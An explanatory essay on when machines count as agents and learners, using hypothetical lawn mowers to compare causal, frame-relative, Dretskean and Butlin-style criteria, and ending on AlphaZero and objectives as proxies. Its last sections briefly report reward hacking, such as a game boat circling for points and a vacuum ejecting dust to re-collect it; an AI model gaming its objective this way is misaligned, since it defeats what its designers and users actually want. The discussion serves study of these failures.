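In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

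They think this improves on Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which considers only what a system actually does and so might mistake the rock for an agent. That comparison also has little evidence to use when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, because there is hardly any behaviour to compress.

Their method is to draw a diagram of causes and then experiment on it. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. The method goes as follows:

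1. Draw what happens in a single run. The mouse's decision affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese.
2. Add a **mechanism** for each of these three variables, meaning whatever determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism of the decision is the mouse's own rule. The mechanism of the position is the slipperiness of the ice, and that of the cheese variable is how often the cheese is on each side. The result is a **mechanised causal graph**.
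3. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and give the mouse enough runs to get used to the change. At first, going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, these figures swap and the mouse changes its rule, so draw an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. If the ice instead makes the mouse slip the wrong way 75% of the time, the figures also swap, so draw an arrow from the ice's mechanism as well.
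4. Find out which change matters to the mouse for its own sake. Hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, and it stops adapting to the ice. The ice mattered only because of the cheese. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism is different, because the cheese has no further effect in the diagram that could explain the mouse's interest in it. As a check, make the mouse's decision have no effect on its position. It then stops adapting to where the cheese is, which confirms that it was adapting in order to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call this a terminal arrow.
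5. Read off the agent. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and a variable whose mechanism sends one is what the decision is for.

The method works only if the mouse can find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct diagram if further assumptions hold, for example that agents always do the best they can and don't switch between equally good rules for no reason.

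### If the blade made grass grow

The same experiment works on mowers. The three variables are the mower's movement, the change in grass height and the reward. Mower A has no reward, so its third variable is whether the owner ends up with short grass. Now suppose that every pass of the blade over tall grass adds six centimetres instead of removing six.

Mower A keeps driving its strips, and the lawn gets taller every time. No arrow runs from the mechanism of the blade to the rule that A follows, so A isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designer had known what the blade did, she would have built something else, perhaps a machine that rolls the grass flat. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat connected to a heater that cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have designed it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together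 with the process that created it counts as an agent.

Suppose C is trained afresh with the new blade. It starts with an estimate of 2.0 for driving over tall grass with the blade on. The first pass brings a reward of −6, and the estimate becomes 2.0 + 0.25 × (−6 − 2.0) = 0, which is below the estimate of 0.5 for driving with the blade off. Further passes would move the blade-on estimate towards −6, while the estimates for the other movements, which earn nothing, would approach 0, so C ends up leaving its blade off.

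If C's software gave the same reward whatever happened to the grass, C's training would be the same whether the blade cut the grass or made it grow. The height of the grass therefore corresponds to the mouse's position, and the reward corresponds to the cheese. If the owner wanted hay and the reward counted centimetres added, C would learn to drive about with the grass-growing blade on.

A trained C that is still learning would adapt quickly. Suppose its estimates are those from the crossed-wires test, which were 5.8 for the blade on, 2.5 for turning and 0.5 for the blade off. Counting only immediate rewards and ignoring random picks, the first two passes lower the blade-on estimate to 2.85 and then to about 0.6, and C starts turning on the spot. After five unrewarded turns, it tries the blade once more, which lowers that estimate to about −1. From then on it leaves the blade off. The crossed-wires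 test took nine passes because a reward of zero lowers an estimate much more slowly than a reward of −6.

If someone switches off C's learning, C behaves like A and drives its blade over tall grass for ever. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

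### Where does the mower end?

Whether a mower is an agent therefore depends on what one counts as part of it. A adapts to the new blade only if its designer is included. C adapts if its training is included, but on its own it adapts only while its learning is on. Both mowers are therefore agents if one includes design and training, and neither is if one excludes both and freezes C's table. They differ only if one leaves out the designer but includes the learning algorithm, in which case C is an agent and A is not.

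The result also depends on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. When the diagram includes all three, their method identifies the blueprint as a decision made for the sake of correct readings. If the blueprint is left out, the method labels the thermometer itself as the decision. They find this reasonable because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but nobody would conclude from the label that the thermometer decided anything.

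In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the problem. They start from a common definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition requires a prior choice. Together, these choices make up a **reference frame**.

- An agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings. But a person feeling their way with a stick might include the stick or not, and a learning program might include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
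- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal diagram shows this depends on which variables are in it, as with the thermometer.
- An agent has a goal. But since one can credit anything with a trivial goal, even a rock, one needs some principle about which goals are meaningful.
- An agent adapts. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if what matters is that it always gives the same output for the same input.

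The last condition is the dispute about the function f again, which turned on whether C's whole history counts as one situation.

Abel and colleagues conclude that we can judge whether a system has agency only relative to a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, though they admit that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have no exact definition of a frame. The examples show that one has to choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good or that there are no facts once someone has chosen. Speed is also relative to a frame, but the road is the right frame for enforcing a speed limit, and a car has a definite speed relative to the road.

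The question often determines the frame. An owner who wants to know whether her new mower will cope with an odd blade should draw the boundary around the machine she received, which excludes the designer. If C arrives with its learning switched on, the learning algorithm is inside the boundary, and C will cope. If the manufacturer trained C in a test garden and then froze its table, the training is outside the boundary, as the design process is, and C will adapt no better than A. But someone investigating why the mower behaves as it does has good reason to include the designer or the test garden.

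Including the designer has a drawback, though. A spade and a gardener together also adapt, because the gardener does. Likewise, A and its designer together pass because she would notice the tall grass and think of something else. Kenton and colleagues' method has a related weakness, which they hope to fix in future work. It merges a person and a robot into a single agent when the two share a goal. C's training gives a better reason to call C and its past together an agent, because once training is under way, it adapts to the blade without anyone having to understand why the grass is getting longer.

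### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a thought experiment that challenges any criterion based on history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson held that it can't recognise them, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them.

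Suppose instead that lightning strikes a scrapyard and produces an exact copy of the trained mower C, including its table. The copy turns at the fence, as C does. C turns there because doing so has led to tall grass in the past, but the copy has no past turns to learn from, and its table holds the same 0.975 by chance.

Drescher's criterion gives the same answer for C and its copy because they have the same structure. The causal definition also gives the same answer for both if their learning is on, since both would adapt to the new blade. But if their learning is off and their histories count, the causal definition gives different answers, even though the two mowers are physically identical. C together with its training counts as an agent, because a different blade during training would have produced a different table. The copy does not, because it had no training and the lightning would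 have produced the same table whatever the blade did.

Someone who thinks that history matters can accept this. Dretske, who held that a machine acquires purposes of its own only by learning, should say that the copy has none when it leaves the scrapyard but will start to acquire some then if its learning is on. This is less strange than it sounds, because people accept similar claims about other things. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote that came about by accident is not money, even though no shopkeeper could tell the difference.

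The alternative view is that goals depend only on how a thing works now. This makes it easier to explain why the copy could be as useful, or as dangerous to the tulips, as C. However, it doesn't fully explain the copy's behaviour, because it accounts for the copy's turns by the numbers in its table but doesn't explain why those numbers suit a garden.

One could object that intuitions about such absurd coincidences are worth little. But copying a mower's table is easy, and a manufacturer might install C's table in ten thousand new mowers that have never touched grass. Unlike the lightning's copy, each of these mowers has its 0.975 because turning at a fence led C to tall grass and the manufacturer copied the result. They have a history of learning, although it took place in another machine.

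### A planner that has learned nothing

The planner poses a different problem for the structural criterion. Its designer wrote the procedure that maps the lawn, the prediction that a pass of the blade leaves the grass short, and the search through possible routes. It works out what would follow from each route and picks the best, so it is a choice machine, yet it has learned nothing, unless filling in a map counts. This would not surprise Drescher, who said that anyone designing intelligent agents to achieve their goals would build in a choice process.

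This is a good objection to using Drescher's distinction as a test for learning, but he was explaining how a deterministic machine can choose. Learning and choosing by consequences are separate properties, and a machine can have either without the other:

| | Works out consequences | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns** | Mower that learns what its blade does and plans accordingly | C |
| **Doesn't learn** | Planner | A |

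The grass-growing blade shows the difference between the two learners. If one of C's four sensors detects tall grass, then 8 of its 16 possible observations include tall grass, and C has to lower its estimate for "blade on" separately for each. The learner in the top left corner could correct a single prediction after one bad pass and replan for the whole lawn.

The planner fares worst. It drives to the tallest patch and makes it taller, so it stays there and doesn't adapt on its own. But Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would adapt if it were aware of the change, and it isn't clear what that means for a planner. Suppose an engineer opens a settings file and changes "a pass shortens the grass" to "a pass lengthens the grass". The planner immediately leaves its blade off. If this edit counts as informing the planner, the planner is an agent, but if it counts as rebuilding part of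 the planner, the engineer is the one who adapted, as with mower A. Either way, the planner differs from mower A because it could work out new behaviour from a single changed fact. Mower A contains no such fact, so the engineer would have to work out its new behaviour herself.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal definition and grade such cases instead of giving a yes or no. Their scales cover how a system generates actions, represents the outcomes of those actions, and adapts. A thermostat reacts, but has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt. A robotic gripper predicts how its grip will move an object and adjusts its policy after successes and failures. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and can change how they learn. On these scales, the planner scores high on outcomes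 and low on adaptation, and C does the reverse. Miehling and colleagues add that the scales concern freedom in choosing means. A system that scores high may still have no say in its ends.

The criteria give different results for the mowers because they test different things. Drescher's criterion is about how a machine selects its actions. The causal definition, applied to the machine alone, tests whether it will cope if its actions start to have different effects. Applied to the machine and its past, the definition tests whether the machine is the way it is because of what its actions do. The world-model theorem concerns how much information about the world a machine's policy must contain, but not where that information came from.

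| Mower | Works out consequences? | Would adapt by itself to the new blade? | Would be different if blades had always made grass grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes, through its designer |
| Planner | Yes | No | Yes, through its designer |
| C, learning on | No | Yes | Yes, through its training |
| C, learning off | No | No | Yes, through its training |
| Lightning's copy of C, learning off | No | No | No |

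None of the yes-or-no columns separates A from both versions of C. Only the reasons in the last column do. A's designer thought about what blades do to grass, while C's table changed because of what its blade did.

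## When does adaptive behaviour in a designed machine count as learning?

Mower B, the one with the map, follows its designer's rules for handling obstacles, but the apple tree is on the map because B ran into the trunk. B qualifies as a learner under the broad definition, since it responds differently to the same corner on its second visit and has fewer collisions. Yet many people would hesitate to say that B has learned to do anything, because it could already steer round marked squares when it left the factory.

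### Six ways to adapt

Mower B is partway along a series of mowers that adapt to their gardens. Something in each mower changes while it runs, but only in ways the designer fixed.

| Kind of adaptation | Example | What changes | What the designer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A mower slows down when thick grass strains its blade motor | Its speed, from moment to moment | The target load and the response to any deviation |
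| Calibration | A mower corrects its figure for the distance it covers per turn of the wheel | One stored number | Which number, and the formula for correcting it |
| Filling in a map | Mower B | A mark for each square | What marks mean and how they affect the route |
| Choosing among stored behaviours | A mower times three mowing patterns and keeps the fastest | Which pattern it uses | All three patterns and the way of comparing them |
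| Reinforcement learning | Mower C | How strongly each situation favours each movement | Sensors, movements, reward formula and update rule |
| Learning how to learn | A mower practises in many gardens until it adapts quickly to new ones | How it adapts | The practice gardens, the reward and the rule for learning from practice |

A mower that slows down in thick grass adapts constantly but stores nothing from the experience, so it will respond to an equally thick patch tomorrow exactly as it did today.

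Calibration makes a lasting change to a machine. Suppose the designer set the mower to assume that it travels 60 centimetres per turn of the wheel, and the tyres have since worn down. The mower counts 20.5 turns between two posts that are 12 metres apart according to its settings, so it changes the figure to about 58.5 centimetres. From then on it responds differently to the same count. That is enough to meet the broad definition of learning, though few people would find it impressive.

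Bryson's *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact* discusses how Cog, a humanoid robot under development at MIT, might acquire its behaviour. It distinguishes calibration, which it calls "required learning", from freer kinds of learning such as "open learning". Required learning adjusts particular parameters in narrow ways, using a mechanism built for that purpose, as when a barn owl adapts its sense of where a sound comes from to the shape of its own head. Open learning uses general techniques to add new skills. By this classification, the calibrating mower and B do required learning, and C does open learning.

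B differs from C in that its designer decided in advance what every possible map would make it do, by writing one rule for using the map. The difference is not due to C being able to store more. On a lawn of a thousand squares, each of which can be unvisited, crossed or blocked, B's map has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, while C's table has about 10⁴⁶².

Like the mower with three patterns, C chooses among things its designer stored. But C's options are single movements, and it chooses one separately for each observation. With three movements and 16 possible observations, C could end up with any of 3¹⁶ policies, about 43 million. Its designer wrote the movements, but she is unlikely to have thought about more than a few of the policies.

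Even the mower that learns how to learn depends on things its designer fixed. It can still count as learning, because animals also depend on things that evolution fixed. Bryson describes an experiment in which rats drank water that had an odd taste and came with flashing lights or a buzzer. Rats that the water made ill learned to avoid the taste but not the lights and noise, while rats that got an electric shock for drinking learned the reverse. The rats still learned, although evolution had limited which connections they could make.

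### Performance and autonomy

In *Machine Learning* (1997), Tom Mitchell defined a program as learning from experience if its performance at some task, by some measure, improves with that experience. If B hits twelve obstacles on its first round of the garden and none on its second, it has learned as measured by collisions, though it may not have learned anything as measured by how evenly it cuts the grass.

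This definition is useful to engineers, who care more about whether a program improves than why, but it is too broad as an account of what learning is. A new mower with stiff wheel bearings will drive straighter after a week's use because the bearings loosen. Its performance has improved with experience in some sense, but it hasn't learned anything. To count as learning, the improvement must depend on information about the task, as B's depends on where it collided.

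Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a related idea, autonomy, which a system lacks to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has perceived. B is partly autonomous, because it relies on its own collisions for the position of the tree but on its designer for what to do about trees. Suppose the children have left a dozen beach balls on the lawn. The sensible response is to push them aside, but B will mark each one and go round it, and will keep going round the empty squares after the balls have blown away. C might discover that it can push a beach ball out of the way.

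A designer's knowledge can also enter a learner in ways that are hard to see from its program. Cohen and Beal (1999), in *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, complained that researchers often adjust the reward and the description of the situations until a reinforcement learner does what they wanted all along. If C's designer changed the reward formula every time C learned something other than neat strips, the strips would be due in large part to her, even though C's learning algorithm stayed the same.

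Cohen and Beal tried to leave more to their robot. They gave it a handful of small programs, for moving, turning and opening its gripper, and a drive to explore things it hadn't done recently or didn't recognise. It recorded about 40 sensor values ten times a second, and statistical procedures grouped the patterns that recurred. Some of the groups corresponded to events such as bumping into a wall or grasping a cup, although nobody had programmed the robot to look for these. The researchers had still supplied the small programs and the drive to explore.

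### The wasp that repeats itself

Russell and Norvig illustrate a lack of autonomy with a digger wasp, a decades-old example of behaviour like mower A's. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter named such behaviour "sphexish", after the wasp's genus, *Sphex*.

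Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty trials in 1879. Fabre also tried another colony of the same species, where the wasps stopped inspecting after a few repeats and dragged their crickets straight in. He dismissed these wasps as exceptions, and most people who retold the story didn't mention them.

Later experimenters also got mixed results. In a 1941 study, Gerard Baerends could make wasps of a related genus repeat the inspection up to twenty times before they broke out of the loop. Walter Teschner, working with another species in the 1950s, got only three or four repeats. He also pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so going back in isn't pointless. Jane Brockmann ran the most careful test in 1985, putting the prey in 15 different places for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps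 repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out, five stopped looking for their prey and four didn't finish for other reasons.

So the wasp is not the automaton of the story. But breaking out of a loop isn't necessarily learning, since a fixed rule such as "after several failures, skip the inspection" would have the same effect. If a wasp had learned from the first day, she should have needed fewer repeats on later days. Around 1900, George and Elizabeth Peckham reported three days of trials with one American wasp. She repeated the inspection four times on the first day, four on the next and seven on the last before dragging her grasshopper straight in. One wasp is very little evidence, though, and Brockmann's retest doesn't settle the matter either. Of 14 wasps she tested again, five broke out and four stayed in the loop.

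Other digger wasp behaviour provides much better evidence of learning. Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and found that a single inspection affected how much food a wasp brought for the rest of that day, and even the next. More recently, Jeremy Field and colleagues studied digger wasps on a heath in Surrey. According to the University of Cambridge, the wasps remembered the locations of up to nine nests, fed their young in order of age and delayed feeding those that had received more food earlier. The University of Exeter adds that wasps waited longer before bringing more food if the researchers had swapped in a larger caterpillar. LBC quotes Field as saying that only 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries went to other females' nests.

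These wasps resemble mower B more than mower A. They find out facts about particular nests, but how they use those facts may well be innate.

### Dretske's test

Fred Dretske thought learning had to do more than store facts. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he tried to show how the content of a thought can help explain what a person does, even though nerves and muscles produce all the movement. He distinguished two kinds of cause, which he later illustrated with a computer in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse is the **triggering cause** of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are **structuring causes**, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

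*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives another example. You are visiting a friend on a warm day when his garage door opens. The heat has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which has switched on the door's motor. That is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps your friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke on his guests.

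Here a person made the connection. Dretske thought that learning can do the same job without one, if three conditions hold:

1. An inner state of the system **indicates** something in its surroundings, meaning that the two reliably go together.
2. The system comes to make some movement when it is in that state.
3. This happens partly because of what the state indicates.

Dretske's main example is a rat in a cage where pressing a lever brings food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. At first this state has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever, but after enough rewards it comes to cause pressing. This would not have happened if the food had not depended on the light. In Dretske's view, the state now has the function of indicating the light and counts as a simple belief, which can be false.

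C passes this test because its grass sensor gets control of the blade only if it indicates tall grass. Suppose half the lawn is tall, each pass with the blade on takes six centimetres off tall grass and nothing off short grass, and only immediate rewards count. If the sensor works, the estimate in C's table for driving with the blade on moves towards 6 when the sensor reads "tall" and towards 0 when it reads "short". If the sensor is broken and gives random readings, half the passes earn 6 after either reading, so both estimates hover around 3 and the reading makes no difference to what C does.

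B seems to fail. The mark for the apple tree indicates the tree, but B would have gone round any marked square from the day it left the factory. Its designer connected marks to steering, just as an engineer connects a metal strip to a heater. The collision added a mark to B's map but did not give marks their effect on B's movement.

But one could instead take B's estimate of its own position as the inner state. Before the collision, the reading for the square beside the trunk led B to drive on, and now the same reading leads it to turn. That is much more like the rat. The third condition is still doubtful, because a single collision marks the square permanently. If B had hit a passing cat, the reading would have gained the same control over its steering without indicating any lasting obstacle. A version of B that marked a square only after several collisions there, and removed the mark when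 the collisions stopped, would have a fairly good claim to pass.

### Objections to Dretske

Dennett objected that evolution should be able to give inner states their roles just as learning can. Butlin considers the reply that without the learning requirement, even simple devices and plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for instance, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have some inner state that tracks the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it seems to assume that plants are not agents.

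Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, attacks the account from another direction, as a theory of why people act. He makes three main points:

- If you were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what they did by their reasons. On Dretske's account you couldn't, because they would have no history of learning.
- A belief doesn't lead to any particular movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want.
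- A state gets the function of indicating something only once it already causes the movement. So its having that function can't explain why it came to cause the movement. Only the earlier correlation can.

These objections are strong against a theory of human reasons but weaker against a test for learning. Except when C picks at random, its inner states do lead to particular movements. A test for learning can also rely on the earlier correlation without the claim about beliefs. Lockery and Stich similarly find that the account fits what biologists know about conditioning quite well and isolates a useful notion for animal psychology, but is a poor model of human thought. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to derive representation from correlation plus function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory.

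### Learning what comes next

Butlin objects that Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, certain patterns of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, they came to cause the answer "panda". This meets all three conditions, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

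This is why he also requires the learning to be sensitive to an output's instrumental value. C meets this requirement because the tall grass that came after the turn at the fence raised its estimate for turning there from 0.4 to 0.975. If the designer changed the reduction factor from 0.9 to 0, the same turn would instead lower the estimate to 0.4 + 0.25 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.3. The altered mower would still learn to cut tall grass in front of it and would still pass Dretske's test, but it would no longer learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

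The two-lever learner fails the requirement because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A mower that plans its routes using only a model from its designer also fails, because it hasn't learned. But a system can pass without predicting where its choices lead. In Monte Carlo control, for example, the system plays through many whole episodes, averages the total reward that followed each choice, and then favours the choices with higher averages. The situations its choices lead to affect what it learns, even though it never represents which situation followed which choice.

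Butlin also considers a network that learns by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its training corrected it only for failing to match the original, whatever its moves brought about. One could object that the two machines might end up with identical networks, and that it is hard to believe one would be an agent and the other wouldn't. Butlin would have to accept this consequence, as he does with Davidson's Swampman, because he thinks agency depends on history.

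Butlin's distinction is about agency rather than learning. He accepts that AlexNet learns, because feedback changes it systematically in ways that improve its performance, so anyone who denies that AlexNet's training is learning can't rely on his argument.

### After the training stops

Engineers often train a network and then freeze its **weights**, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. Mower C with its learning switched off is a simple case. Experience no longer changes how it responds, so it is no longer a learner. But it isn't a fixed-routine system either, because it learned its responses earlier rather than getting them from its designer. It resembles a person who can still ride a bicycle after a brain injury that prevents them from learning new skills.

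Butlin argues that a system can still be an agent after its learning is frozen, because its outputs count as actions if the right kind of learning produced them. On this view, a system becomes an agent gradually during training and stays one. Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about most frozen policies because they asked whether the system would still adapt. Butlin's approach is more helpful for explaining why the mower turns at the fence, and theirs for predicting whether it will adapt to an unfamiliar blade.

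*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines exactly what it means to stop learning. It starts with a **basis**, a chosen set of possible behaviours, such as every policy that a certain network could have with different weights. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each new experience. The system stops learning if it reaches a point after which it always behaves like the same member, which *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes as permanently adopting one fixed base behaviour. A **continual learning agent** never reaches that point.

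Abel and colleagues illustrate the idea by comparing two Q-learning systems in a world that switches between ten versions with different walls and rewards. At each step there is a one in a thousand chance of a switch, and the systems are not told when one happens. One system kept its learning rate at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced its rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the system that kept learning received more reward on average. Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising, but it shows why a designer might not want learning to end.

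By this definition, C could stop learning even while its learning algorithm is running. Suppose its highest estimate for tall grass is 5.8 and the next highest is 2.5. A wet day brings a reward of 4, which lowers the 5.8 to 5.35. That is still the highest estimate, so C does the same thing as before. If the order of its estimates never changes again, C will keep the same policy permanently.

The definition's weakness is that the result depends on the basis. One possible basis has a member that always drives forward, another that always backs up, and so on for each of mower A's movements. In a fenced garden, A keeps switching between these forever, so relative to this basis it is a continual learning agent. If the basis contains A's own program, A has settled on one member from the start and doesn't count as learning. Abel and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many ways to see any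 system as searching through a basis that doesn't contain it.

They reply that any definition of learning probably needs some reference point of this kind, and that in practice a designer's choices supply one. This answer is reasonable for C, because its table is a real part of the machine and its algorithm does search through possible tables. Nobody would choose the strange basis for A except to make a point. But their definition of a continual learning agent also doesn't require improvement. A mower that picked a new policy at random every morning would qualify, so the definition still needs something like Mitchell's condition.

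### Learning with frozen weights

Some networks go on improving within a run after their weights have stopped changing, which researchers call **in-context learning**. The network needs some memory of what has happened so far. Suppose one of two levers pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and nothing tells the network which is which. On its first pull it wins half the time. If it then stays with a lever that won and leaves one that lost, it will be on the better lever for its second pull 90% of the time, so its chance of winning is:

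0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A machine that takes all its results into account will choose the better lever about 97% of the time by the fourth pull and win about 88% of the time. Its weights are the same as at the start, and only its memory of the results has changed.

In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) and Yan Duan and colleagues (*RL²*) trained networks to do this kind of thing. Both groups used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, and gave the network its last action and reward as inputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights over many problems with different odds. When Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and set new problems, their network tried the levers and came to favour the better one. It did about as well as algorithms designed specifically for such problems. Slow learning during training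 had produced a faster kind of learning that still worked after the slow learning stopped.

Large language models can also adapt to a task from a few worked examples in a prompt, although their basic training only teaches them to predict the next word. Adrian de Wynter argued in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) that this is learning in the mathematical sense, but found in large-scale tests that models had limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. Benoit Dherin and colleagues showed in *Learning without training* (2025) that, under simplifying assumptions, the context has the same effect on part of the network as a small change to some of its weights. If so, unchanged stored weights are a poor reason to say that nothing has been learned.

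A hypothetical mower, D, has a network with a memory. Its manufacturer trained it in thousands of gardens, with its blade wires reversed in half of them, and then froze the weights. When a repairer crosses D's blade wires, D makes one pass, the grass stays tall, and D switches to the other blade command. C needed nine unrewarded passes and six unrewarded turns to recover from the same fault with its learning on, and never recovered with its learning off.

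During that pass, D works internally much as B does at the apple tree. Each stores a fact about the world in memory and already has a way of using such facts. B's designer wrote its way of using them, whereas D's came from training. D may also fail as badly as B when it encounters something its practice gardens never contained, such as a fault that swaps the blade with the steering.

### One threshold or several?

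The tests give different results for these machines:

| System | Has it improved through experience? | Did learning give an inner state its role? | Did that learning respond to later consequences? | Does experience still change its responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| AlexNet, after training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C, reduction factor of 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
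| C, learning on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, learning off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D, weights frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Genuine learning" can therefore refer to any of several thresholds. Mitchell's, Dretske's and Butlin's conditions are increasingly strict, at least for these machines. Whether a system is still changing is a separate matter, since AlexNet passes a stricter test than B even though B is still changing and AlexNet isn't. So the machines can't all be ranked on a single scale of genuine learning.

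If we want a single threshold between learners and machines that follow their designer's routines, the best case is for Dretske's. It depends on whether experience or the designer connected a situation to a response, which is what people usually have in mind when they contrast A with C. But the line isn't sharp, because a designer could move B across it by making B's marks depend on more collisions. As it stands, B has learned where the apple tree is, but it hasn't learned to steer round trees, because its designer had already built in that response.

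## Does a machine given only an objective acquire goals of its own?

Mower C's designer did not specify how to mow, but supplied much else, including the list of movements and the formula for the reward. In board games, engineers have come closer to giving a machine only an objective, since the rules already define winning.

### What AlphaZero started with

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It began with random moves and studied no human games.

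AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. During training, the program searched 800 continuations before each move, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly. At the end of the game, the rules determined the actual result. An algorithm then adjusted the network to move its estimates towards that result and its move probabilities towards the choices made by the search. For example, if the network had estimated 0.2 for a position and the player went on to lose, the squared error was (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and the adjustment lowered the estimate for similar positions.

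In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. The full training took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played Stockfish a hundred times, winning 28 games and drawing 72.

| | Stockfish | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | From its programmers | From its programmers |
| What counts as winning | From its programmers | From its programmers |
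| Method of search | Tailored to chess | General, also used for go and shogi |
| Value of pieces, pawn structure, safety of the king | From its programmers, with some automatic tuning | Learned |
| Openings | A prepared book | Learned |
| Endgames with up to six pieces | Tables worked out in advance | Learned |

Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge of each game that they built into the program. The network's layout matches the grid of the board. For chess, its inputs include castling rights and repeated positions, and its output has a place for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, from which the program removes the illegal ones. The amount of random exploration depends on how many legal moves a typical position has. Games that go on too long count as draws.

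AlphaZero learned chess "from scratch" in the sense that it was given no chess strategy. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. But its programmers alone chose its goal. If they had reversed the scoring so that the checkmated player received +1, the same program would presumably have become very good at getting checkmated.

### A proxy in a different place

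The objective is the designer's attempt to write down what she wants, so it is a proxy, just as mower A's behaviours are. In chess, +1 for a win is an excellent objective if she wants a strong program, but a worse one if she wants a patient opponent for her eight-year-old.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a designer's wishes, the blueprint she writes, and some kind of objective that the machine's behaviour then reveals. For a learner, the blueprint is the scoring rule. Mower C has one, while mower A's designer went straight from her wishes to the behaviour. Both machines therefore depend on a proxy for the designer's wishes, a set of movements for A and a measure of success for C.

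The two kinds of machine therefore tend to fail differently. Mower A fails when its movements no longer suit the garden, usually by not coping, as when it jams against a wheelbarrow. A learner can cope very well but use its abilities for the wrong thing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a boat in a racing game that went round and round collecting points instead of finishing the race, and a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more.

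A learner can also get stuck in a corner, and a fixed routine can also succeed at the wrong task, as when a thermostat beside a candle keeps its sensor at 20 degrees while the room stays cold. But a learner is much more likely to exploit a flaw in its designer's thinking, because it searches for high scores. A fixed routine exploits such a flaw only if the designer happened to write the exploit.

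### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than take it literally, and should consider where she expected the robot to work.

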